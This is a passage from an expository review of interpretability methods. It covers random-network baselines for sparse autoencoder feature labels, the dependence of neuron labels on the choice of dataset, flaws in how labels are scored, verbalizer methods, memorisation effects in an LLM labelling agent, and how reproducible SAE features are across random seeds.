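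In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model overlapped with those for its randomised versions, while the noise control stayed near chance. The scores did separate trained from randomised versions of smaller models, such as Pythia-70M, where the randomised versions scored relatively low. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear separation in one-layer transformers. Researchers who had compared trained and randomised versions of small models only would therefore have trusted the score on larger models, where it no longer distinguished the two.

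The results for reconstruction were similar. SAEs reconstructed the activations of random and trained models about equally well, but often did far worse on the noise control. On some measures, the re-randomised models were closer to the trained model than the step 0 model was. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because re-randomising preserves the overall size of the trained weights, which can differ greatly from their size at the start of training. How much a trained model differs from a random baseline therefore depends partly on which baseline is used.

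One standard measure doesn't allow this comparison. It measures how much of a model's ability to predict text remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations, and a random model can't predict text in the first place.

Heap and colleagues expected the features themselves to differ even where the scores did not. Looking for a simple measure of how abstract a feature is, they calculated the entropy of its activity over tokens:

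H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token t, in the examples used to write its label. A feature active on only one token has zero entropy, and one whose activity is spread evenly over eight tokens has entropy log 8, or three bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models it was generally lower and did not rise, because most features responded to only one or a few tokens.

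Heap and colleagues acknowledge that entropy alone is a poor measure of abstractness. The noise control had consistently high entropy, although its features were about as far from abstract concepts as possible. But entropy and the label score together separate the three conditions. Labels for the random models score well and describe features tied to particular tokens. In the noise control, features spread over many tokens and their labels score poorly. Only the later layers of trained models have features that spread over many tokens and labels that still predict them.

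The study used one family of models, one text collection and one labelling model. Heap and colleagues got similar results when they varied the dictionary size and, in some experiments, trained the SAEs on a billion tokens.

### What a random network contains

A natural reply is that a random transformer is not empty. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz + noise, where the columns of D are the directions and most of the amounts in z are zero. If the layer multiplies x by any matrix W, random or not, the output is:

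Wx = (WD)z + W·noise

The multiplication changes the directions but not the amounts z along them, so an SAE can look for the same sparse structure before and after it. Text already has sparse structure, since only one of tens of thousands of possible tokens occurs at each position.

Layers that also apply a nonlinear function may even add sparse structure. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random MLP and found that SAEs could compress the output almost as well when the input was Gaussian noise as when it was sparse. They leave open whether preserving structure or adding it matters more in random transformers. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that even untrained transformers favour particular tokens, and that these preferences differ between random starting points and persist through training.

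An SAE-based explanation of a random network could thus be correct. If a feature is active only on the token "lied", the label "the word 'lied'" is accurate. But if the labelling model calls the feature "deception", that label might score well too, because a scorer given that label would probably pick the excerpts containing "lied". The label would be misleading, since the network has learned nothing about deception or anything else.

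A failed null control shows that a particular score, as computed, does not separate what a network learned from what the text, tokens and architecture supply without learning. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with recordings of brain activity, likewise uses random models only to test whether training adds predictive power beyond the architecture, the tokenizer and the fitted readout. If the control fails, researchers can no longer infer from a label's high score that the network learned the concept. The label can still be true, and researchers may have other evidence for it.

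The two networks could also have equal averages without having equally good features. A trained model could have a minority of features that no random model has, and these might barely change an average over 100 sampled features. Heap and colleagues think that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation. But showing this for a particular feature takes evidence about that feature beyond its high score, since high scores are also common among features of random models.

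The control is also easier to pass in some domains. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because rare words often correspond to rare concepts, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be sparse in the record of a game. If so, null controls are most needed for labels that someone could guess from the words alone.

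### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and asked how much the SAE has to learn in order to score well.

They began with artificial data for which they knew the right answer. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated data points by adding together about 20 of them at a time. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 dictionary directions, set to use 20 at a time, so the settings matched the data exactly. For each true direction, they looked for the closest direction in the dictionary by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They also measured explained variance:

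explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

In this formula x̂ is the reconstruction and x̄ is the average data point, so a perfect reconstruction scores 1 and always guessing the average scores 0.

They tested four designs. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest directions for each input, while BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more than others. JumpReLU learns an activity threshold, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of different sizes. When all the true directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance. Only three of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any direction in the BatchTopK dictionary.

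In a more realistic version, some directions were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three only 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. At the frequencies used here, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activity, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data while missing most of the directions that generated it. Researchers studying real networks could measure the variance explained but not the share of true directions recovered, because nobody has a list of the true features.

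For the tests on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained three baselines in which part of the SAE was random:

- In the *frozen decoder*, the dictionary directions are random and fixed. The encoder, which decides when each feature is active, can still learn.
- In the *frozen encoder*, random fixed weights largely determine when each feature is active. The SAE can learn only the activity thresholds and the dictionary directions.
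- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions start random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

The table gives average results over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 directions active at a time. Probing measures how well a simple classifier can identify a concept, such as a person's profession, from the single most relevant feature; guessing would score 0.5. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact in the model's output without altering related ones, for example placing Paris in Japan without changing the language spoken there.

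| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Interpretability scores were also close. GPT-4o-mini labeled 200 features from each SAE, then used each label to predict which of 100 text sequences would activate the feature. The average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. The baselines had features with labels such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", and a reader could not tell from such labels that the SAE was partly random.

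Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every measure. Among the baselines, the frozen decoder scores best on probing but is much worse at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder scores best on editing. In statistical tests across three model layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs per SAE, the tests could easily have missed real differences in the remaining comparisons.

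Some of the near-ties may come from the tests themselves. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated this kind of probing test five times on a single SAE from the same layer of the same model. Two single-run scores had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, which is more than the 0.03 gap between the fully trained SAE and the frozen decoder. Averaging over runs reduces this noise, but the test still has little power to detect a gap that small.

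Another weakness of the editing score is that it averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen baseline explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE of the same design. Both scores are close to 0.5, so the near tie means little. The soft-frozen SAE's 0.73 on Gemma is a more serious challenge because it is well above what a useless edit would get.

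The soft-frozen SAE can learn a good deal about the network's features, even though it has essentially no chance of containing their directions exactly. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of any given direction lying within reach of one of the 73,728 starting points is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point still allows a decoder vector to turn by about 37 degrees. A vector that starts perpendicular to a true feature can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

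Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the highest possible similarity to about 0.31. The probing score then fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. These scores therefore depend little on how closely the dictionary can approach the network's directions, although the baseline is less random than its name suggests.

The interpretability result needs a similar qualification. A label describes when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder. The soft-frozen SAE has a fully trained encoder applied to a fully trained language model, so its labels may correctly describe patterns the encoder found there. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. The baselines therefore give no reason to think that the labels are wrong about when features are active, but they do undermine the inference from a good label to the claim that the network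 itself uses that dictionary direction. Researchers make this inference whenever they steer a model with a direction because of its label.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the three baselines on the same data and report the gap on each measure.

### Treating an explanation as an estimate

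Méloux and colleagues want to make such comparisons a routine part of statistics. Their simplest proposal is a test against many random networks. Researchers apply a method to the trained network and record a score, then randomise the network B times and apply the same method to each version. The p-value is:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

In probing, researchers train a simple classifier to predict a property from a network's activations. One test compared classifiers trained on BERT, a language model from 2018, with classifiers trained on 20 randomised versions of it. Classifiers trained on any layer of the real BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance, but none did significantly better than those trained on the random networks. For identifying parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, classifiers trained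 on BERT's middle layers did do significantly better, although the advantage was much smaller than a comparison with simple guessing had suggested.

Random networks can do well on sentiment because their activations still reflect which words they received, and a review that contains "awful" is probably negative. The test is also strict when B is only 20. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or 0.048, so a single random network that does as well as the trained one is enough to prevent a significant result. The trained network's advantage over the random ones did grow in the later layers, and it might have been significant with more randomised versions.

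Méloux and colleagues call this kind of control "a very low bar". A feature labelled "French" that detects accented letters could still beat every random network. Passing the control shows that training contributed something, but to show what, researchers have to compare the label with the specific alternatives they want to rule out.

Their larger proposal is therefore to treat an explanation as an estimate, in the way that a poll result is an estimate of how people will vote. Researchers first specify the questions that the explanation should answer about the network, such as what the output will be if someone removes a given component. They then specify what form the explanation may take, and how to measure the error in its answers. The error of an explanation e is:

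L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

Here D measures how far apart two answers are. The best explanation is the one with the smallest error, and researchers should report how uncertain they are about which one that is. People can choose different questions for different purposes. If several explanations do equally well on the chosen questions, researchers should report all of them instead of picking one. Méloux and colleagues think such ties are common, and cite a proof that some methods for matching networks to algorithms can succeed even on random networks.

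This framework is demanding, and most feature labels are too vague to use with it, but researchers can apply its central idea without the full framework. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tests whether the information that people decode from a transformer's activations was already present in static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every context. The researchers remove the part of the activations that the static vectors can predict, then try to decode the information again.

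Decoding might get worse only because so much was removed, so they also remove a random part that accounts for the same amount of variation. The fitting procedure itself could also cause the drop, so they repeat the removal with each static vector assigned to the wrong item. Neither comparison uses a random network, but each addresses a specific objection that a random network would leave open.

### Measures that pass the control

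One commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers accepted the results on random transformers as valid but thought the labelling pipeline partly explained them. This is a second-hand summary, but later work shows that the outcome depends on the method and the measure.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a transformer's own dimensions, without training an SAE. Its average detection score was 0.80 for a trained Qwen model and 0.61 for an untrained one. The scores were 0.76 and 0.60 for Gemma, and 0.84 and 0.68 for Mistral. Of the 175 features tested, none reached the required score of 0.75 in untrained Qwen or Gemma, but 11 did in untrained Mistral. The researchers used only one random starting point per model. They attribute the remaining success on untrained models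 to similarities between input embeddings that survive random processing, which is roughly what Heap and colleagues' argument implies.

Another approach is to keep the label score but require further evidence. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) repeated the comparison on GPT-2 and again found high label scores on a random model. But when the researchers trained several SAEs on the random model's activations, the same features did not reappear. Checking whether features reappear could therefore help distinguish trained models from random ones where the label score cannot.

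A new measure needs its own control, because even a plausible measure can give worse SAEs higher scores. Chanin tracked SAEs through training with a test that removes features associated with a misleading cue, such as gender in a classifier meant to recognise professions. The test then measures how much less the classifier relies on that cue. When it removed 500 features, scores fell as training went on, as did scores on a related test. Taken at face value, these results would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. The label score had no such obvious fault and varied by only about 0.5% between runs, but a score that random networks can match may be just as repeatable.

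In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) designed measures for image models that would compare trained SAEs with untrained ones. They match groups of SAE features to attributes that people have marked in photographs, then subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, because a larger dictionary finds more matches by chance. They also make pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one, and check whether the features matched to "striped belly" switch on. Of the measures they evaluated, only these two reliably separated trained SAEs from untrained ones.

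Increasing the dictionary size tended to improve the matches but make the features respond less reliably to the changed attribute, so a researcher who used only the matching score might choose the worse SAE. The untrained SAE is also easier to beat than Korznikov and colleagues' baselines, which learn everything except the frozen part. Both measures also rely on a list of attributes that people chose. They can show that a feature corresponds to something on the list, but they miss features that the network relies on and no annotator thought to mark.

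## Does a label come from the network or from whoever writes it?

When people label parts of a network, they choose a list of attributes, which texts or images to run through the network, who or what will read the results, and how to score the label. If changing one of these choices changes the label while the network stays the same, the label reflects that choice as well as the network.

### The choice of data

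*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gives an early example of a neuron whose apparent meaning depended on the text used to study it. Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 164,246 questions from Quora through the model and read the ones that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer. Several were about the meaning of a song. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples for the same neuron began with a date and reported an event. Among sentences from novels, they described somebody taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who used only one of these collections would have seen a clear pattern and had little reason to doubt it.

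To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set was chosen. Each set held the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets and only 14% of the sets of random sentences, so they were not seeing patterns everywhere. But they also both found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which BERT has no known reason to use. Across four text collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

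Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours with something in common. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, and a simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's collection from its activations. The sentences furthest along the same direction may therefore be about songs in one collection and dates in another. A label attributes these patterns to the neuron, but they are real patterns in how the sentences are arranged.

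Within a single collection, about a quarter of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less common as the neuron's activity rose. Only 7.4% of pairs showed a steady trend in both the novels and one of the Wikipedia collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend routinely testing labels on several collections, which can show whether a pattern holds widely or only in the text the labeller examined.

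When people label an image model's neurons, their choice of pictures often also determines which labels are possible. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues studied a network that recognises scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. They labelled its neurons with NetDissect, which gives a neuron the annotated concept that best matches its activity. They did this with two different collections of photographs in which people had marked objects. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels. Neuron 239 was labelled "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other.

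When the researchers checked a neuron against its concept from the other collection, the score usually fell below the method's own threshold for a match. This suggests that most of these neurons weren't responding to both concepts, such as pool tables and horses. The researchers also used each collection to find directions for 32 concepts, such as "ceiling" and "box". The directions detected their concepts well within their own collections, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. The "box" direction a researcher finds in this network therefore depends partly on which photographs they use.

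The annotated concepts can also be ones the network is unlikely to use. One method explained a network's recognition of bathrooms with the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that each of these was harder to learn from image features than "bathroom" itself, so the network may recognise the room without first recognising its fittings. People think of a bathroom as a room with a toilet and a shower, and the method could only use objects that people had annotated.

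### Wrong labels with high scores

A language model can write a label using any concept it has words for, so the scoring step has to reject the labels that don't fit. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL and scored the labels by simulation. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the labels that scored at least 0.8, a score reached by fewer than 1% of neurons.

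They checked each label for two kinds of error. To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and write them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron was active on them. To find false negatives, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether those passages fit the label. This gives two measures:

precision = (inputs that fit the label and activate the neuron) / (inputs that fit the label)

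recall = (inputs that fit the label and activate the neuron) / (inputs that activate the neuron)

On average, a neuron was inactive on about a third of the inputs that its label described (precision 0.64), and half of the inputs that activated it did not fit the label (recall 0.50). One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active in a sentence about Wednesday and in one about the Declaration of Independence, but it did not respond to "Thursday" in another sentence. The labels still carried some information, since randomly assigned labels scored zero on a combined measure.

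These labels had scored well because of how Bills and colleagues chose the examples. For each neuron they used ten excerpts, five with the strongest activity and five drawn at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about half of what it names, but the score can fall only if "2001" appears among the five random excerpts. If a share r of all excerpts contain it, the probability of that is:

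1 − (1 − r)⁵ ≈ 5r

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the error goes unnoticed about 99.5% of the time. Huang and colleagues find it because they take examples from the label itself, so about half of their test sentences would contain "2001".

The researchers also tested whether the labelled neurons affect the model's output. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, giving them the values they take on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers patched neurons in this way on several tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places, using neurons whose labels matched the concept and starting with the highest-scoring ones. On most tasks, this changed the answer about as often as patching the same number of random neurons, and only neurons with labels about numbers did better.

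Part of this failure comes from using neurons as the unit, because the researchers found no task in which changing one neuron changed the answer. But when they chose neurons by how well their activity correlated with the concept, rather than by GPT-4's labels, the effects were much larger. This comparison somewhat favours the correlation method, which used the test inputs to choose the neurons. It still shows that some sets of neurons influenced the answers and that GPT-4's labels were a poor guide to which ones.

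Vague wording is a further problem. More than 30% of the labels in the GPT-2 XL collection contain the phrase "related to". For example, "mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food or only things that go on a pizza. Huang and colleagues point out that people would settle such a question by talking to each other. A scoring model can't do that, but if it was trained on the same kind of text as the labelling model, it may well apply the label to the same foods that the labelling model would. The label's score then depends partly on patterns of language use that the two models share.

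One way to check a score is to damage a correct label and see whether the score falls. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) did this for 18 measures in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. Their introductory example uses six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that is active on exactly the three pets. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

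| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision can't be used to distinguish the label "pet" from the narrower "dog", or recall to distinguish it from the broader "animal". The general tests also compare the correct label with a narrower and a broader one. In the missing labels test, the researchers take the inputs that fit the correct label and unmark each with probability one half. In the extra labels test, they mark random additional inputs until the label covers twice as many. A measure passes if its score falls noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, with both real and idealised neurons.

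The five measures that passed were correlation, cosine similarity, F1 (which combines precision and recall), IoU, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Many of the others failed because neurons and features are often active on very few inputs. Suppose a neuron is active on one input in a thousand and its label fits perfectly. Broadening the label to cover twice as many inputs makes it wrong on one input in a thousand, so accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.999, while IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. SAE features are designed to be active rarely, so this problem is serious for their labels.

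A common way to evaluate a label is to show people the inputs with the strongest activity and ask whether the label fits them. This measures only recall, and its score never fell in the extra labels test. Correlation passed that test when the researchers drew inputs uniformly, but when they took half of the inputs from those with the strongest activity, as Bills and colleagues had, its score fell for only about 60% of neurons. Bricken and colleagues had sampled the same way to evaluate their SAE features but used a different kind of correlation, which did no better.

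The sampling method therefore tends to accept labels that are too broad, such as "deception" for a feature active only on "lied". Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing both tests is a minimum requirement. The tests cover only which inputs activate a feature, not whether the network uses it.

### Whose knowledge is in the description?

In some newer methods, a language model describes another model's activations directly instead of reading excerpts. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) calls the model under study the target and the model that describes it the verbalizer. The target reads a text, researchers copy activations from one of its layers into the verbalizer, and the verbalizer answers a question about them. In Patchscopes, researchers copy the activations at one token. In Latent Interpretation Tuning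 (LIT), they first train the verbalizer to answer questions about activations, then copy the activations at every token.

An answer tells researchers something new only if it contains what Li and colleagues call privileged information, which is information that is available from the target's internal states but not from prompting it. Earlier researchers had tested these methods with factual questions. For example, the target might read a text that mentions the United States, and the verbalizer would have to name the country's currency. Other questions were about the sport an athlete plays or the company that makes a product. Li and colleagues repeated these tests on Llama 3, using copies of it as both target and verbalizer. They also gave the model the original text and the question without any activations.

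A high score on this benchmark doesn't require access to activations. For Llama 3, LIT and the model that saw only the text both answered 64% of the questions correctly on average, while Patchscopes answered 38%. On Llama 3, LIT did better than text alone on athletes' sports (84% against 76%) and worse on the countries that dishes come from (45% against 58%). For Ministral, another model of about the same size, the averages were 61% for LIT, 68% for text alone and 27% for Patchscopes.

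The verbalizer in LIT never sees the text, so it must get something from the activations. It might be recovering the text and then answering from general knowledge. To test whether this is possible, the researchers trained another copy of Llama 3 on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from layer 15 activations. Given the activations at every token, it could recover phrases such as "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" almost exactly. Given one token's activations, it kept the idea of a team moving to a new stadium but changed the details to the Toyota Center in 2007. When an ordinary copy of Llama 3 answered the questions from the full reconstructions, its average was again 64%. LIT's verbalizer could therefore be answering from recovered text, but the experiment doesn't show that it does.

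The benchmark can't distinguish the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's because both know that the United States uses the dollar. Li and colleagues therefore gave the two models different knowledge. They invented people with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, kind of music and board game, and trained only the target on biographies of them and interviews with them. There were three versions:

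- In the *original* version, the details match what one might guess from the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket.
- In the *shuffled* version, the researchers reassigned the details, so that Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing.
- In the *fantasy* version, names and details are both invented. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

LIT named the right country 72% of the time in the original version, but only 3% of the time in the shuffled version. In the fantasy version, both LIT and Patchscopes scored zero on every question. The verbalizer's answers also matched the original details more often than the shuffled ones, even when the target had learned the shuffled ones. It apparently picked up the name and guessed the rest, rather than reading the target's memory of the biographies.

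The zeros may also have occurred because the target's activations held little of this information in any readable form. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations in a simplified fantasy version with at most ten possible answers to each question. It was right only 18% to 38% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing, so even a perfectly faithful verbalizer might not have done much better.

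Their last experiment avoids this difficulty. They trained the verbalizer on the fantasy people and used a target that had not been trained on them. No answer could come from the target, so a faithful verbalizer should score zero. LIT was right 27% of the time on average and Patchscopes 37%. With a target that had been trained on the fantasy people, the averages were 24% and 35%. Training the target on the facts made almost no difference to how often the verbalizer reported them, and a user of either method would have had no warning that the answers did not come from the target.

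These experiments used question answering and models with about 8 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues do not conclude that verbalizers are useless. The last experiment meets the conditions for a discriminating test, because the two hypotheses predict different scores and the verbalizer's fluency can't eliminate the difference. The same problem probably affects labels written from excerpts. When a labelling model reads 40 passages and writes "expressions of guilt", it may have used the activity marks to identify which passages and tokens matter, or it may have summarised the passages as it would have without the marks.

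### An agent that knew the answer

A labelling model can bring knowledge about the world to its explanation of a network, and its training data may also have included the interpretability literature. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, to explain the components of circuits that other researchers had already found. For each component, the agent ran attention and patching experiments, wrote several hypotheses, and designed more experiments to distinguish them. It chose when to stop, and averaged 14 experiments per component. Haklay and colleagues compared it with a one-shot system, in which Claude explained each component straight away from a fixed set of results.

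The systems were tested on six tasks, including the indirect object task in two models. GPT-5 matched each explanation to one of the published descriptions for that circuit, and the system scored a point if the description was of the right component. By this standard, both systems came fairly close to the human experts. The agent did about as well as the one-shot system, so its extra experiments made little difference to its score.

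The standard itself had faults. The published label counted as the correct answer, so when the agent found no consistent previous-token pattern in the Pythia-160M "previous-token head", the disagreement counted against it, even though Haklay and colleagues' own check of the head supported the agent's finding. The judge also had to choose from the list of published descriptions, even if an explanation resembled none of them. The circuit that compares years in GPT-2 Small has only two published descriptions, so a judge choosing at random would be right about half the time.

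Another disputed label is "value fetcher," applied to 40 heads in LLaMA-7B. The model is given sentences such as "The apple is in box C" and must later output what the box contains. These heads supposedly find the right object and copy it. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples and reported that only 12 attended most to the right object in more than half of them. One did so in 90% of the examples and another in 2%. The label could still fit the group as a whole, but it would often be wrong for a head picked at random.

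Then the researchers asked Claude to describe the indirect object circuit without tools or data. It correctly listed the three name movers, four S-inhibition heads and four induction heads by layer and number, and described their roles. GPT-5 also recalled the circuit, but it got one S-inhibition head wrong and misattributed the work to Anthropic. So both the judge and the system it was judging had learned the published answer before the test began.

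Nothing in the agent's ordinary behaviour would have revealed this. Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations avoided the paper's terms, although one explanation of head 9.9 did describe a "name mover" pattern. Its answers were also imperfect, which could have suggested that it was working them out. For the task about boxes, Claude said it did not know of a published circuit but still guessed an outline much like the published one. Anyone who thinks about how to look up a box's contents will probably arrive at similar steps, so even without memorisation an agent can agree with the literature before running an experiment.

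To see how much the evidence mattered, the researchers corrupted it. They shuffled each set of experimental results and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Both systems scored about as well as before until α passed 0.7, then their scores fell sharply. If Claude had been reciting the paper, its scores should have stayed high even at α = 1, so recall alone doesn't explain its performance. But the experiment doesn't rule out that Claude used its memory of the paper to interpret real results. A system doing that would also fail once the results became meaningless, and while it would respond to the evidence, it would still favour the published reading whenever the evidence was ambiguous.

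### Exchanging components

Haklay and colleagues also tried a test that needs no published answer and no judge. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging them should make little difference to the model. A head has one set of weights that determines where it attends and another that determines what it writes. The researchers exchanged each set between two heads in turn and measured how far the model's probabilities for the next token moved, averaged over 40 examples. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is:

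distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ (change from exchanging where they attend + change from exchanging what they write)

They then used these distances to evaluate ways of sorting heads into groups. For each head, let a be its average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The head's silhouette score is:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is close to 1 when a head is much more like its own group than any other, and negative when it is closer to another group. For the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Small, the groups that Wang and colleagues published averaged 0.21, compared with 0.03 for the agent's groups and −0.28 for random groups. The published groups also scored higher than random ones on the other four tasks, although they scored only 0.02 on a task about the colours of objects. On most tasks, groupings that scored higher also agreed more with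 the published ones, but in Pythia-160M there was almost no relationship.

This supports how the published explanation of the indirect object circuit groups the heads, because the network determines what happens after an exchange and neither Claude nor GPT-5 has any influence on it. It doesn't support the names, since every distance and score would stay the same if someone renamed the name movers "grammar heads". The measure can also make two heads look alike because neither has much effect on the output. Haklay and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. It would help most when combined with a test of what the name predicts, such as which word the model will output after an exchange.

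### How published labels come back as confirmation

Suppose a paper names a circuit, and the name and its explanation spread through tutorials, surveys and later papers. Developers train language models on this text. A research team then prompts one of these models to explain the circuit, a second model judges that the explanation matches the paper, and the team reports that an automated system has reproduced the finding. Both models' outputs may derive from the original paper, so their agreement, like that of the followers of Goldman's guru, may add no independent evidence for the finding.

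In the earlier worked example, a labeller accepts a true label with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.3, so an independent labeller's agreement multiplies the odds that the label is true by three. Now suppose the labeller repeats the published label from memory with probability 0.8, and otherwise judges independently. The probability of agreement is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98 for a true label and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86 for a false one, so agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.14.

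The simplest control is to have the same labeller answer without the activations or experimental results, and to score that answer in the same way. Only the improvement that comes with the evidence supports the label, so this control accounts for both guessing and memory. Li and colleagues use it in their text-only comparison, and it would also work for Haklay and colleagues' agent. Asking the agent whether it recognises a task isn't enough, because Claude made a good guess at the outline of a circuit it claimed not to know.

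Researchers can give the labeller evidence that conflicts with what it expects. They could show an agent the results for an induction head but say they came from head 9.9, which the literature describes as a name mover. If the agent described a name mover, it would be repeating the literature. For a feature label, they could keep the same 40 excerpts but move the activity marks to the tokens that activate a different feature. If the label stayed the same, it would be a summary of the excerpts. Shuffling the results, as Haklay and colleagues did, is less informative, because a labeller with no usable evidence may fail whether or not it has a preferred answer.

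Researchers can also study something that the labeller can't have read about. Li and colleagues suggest training the target on facts that the verbalizer lacks, or using facts from after the verbalizer's training data ends. They also suggest collecting questions that the two models answer differently, then checking whether the verbalizer switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations. A similar test for circuits would use an unpublished circuit, or one planted in a network for the purpose. Any judge of the labels shouldn't have read about the subject either, and the surest way to avoid that problem is to replace the judge with a test of whether the label predicts activity or the result of an intervention.

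These controls remove what a labeller remembers about a particular network, but the labeller still has only the concepts it learned from human writing. Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in something stricter than ordinary language, such as a programming language. A short program that returns "active" for the tokens 2000 to 2003 leaves a scorer no room for generous interpretation, and anyone can run it on new text and count the errors. Whoever writes the program must still decide which properties of the text it may refer to.

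## Do separate runs, methods and research teams reach the same explanation?

Researchers usually label features from a single sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its training starts from random weights, and different starting weights might not have produced the same feature. In that case, researchers could learn little about the network from the label, even if it correctly describes when the feature is active. They can test for this by repeating the work with a new training run, another method or another team.

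### Changing only the random seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 directions and received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights.

An SAE's features come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them across SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once using the features' dictionary directions and once using their encoder weights. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features met this standard, and 30% did for SAEs with 131,000 directions on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia,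 about 35% of the features in any one SAE had no counterpart in the other eight.

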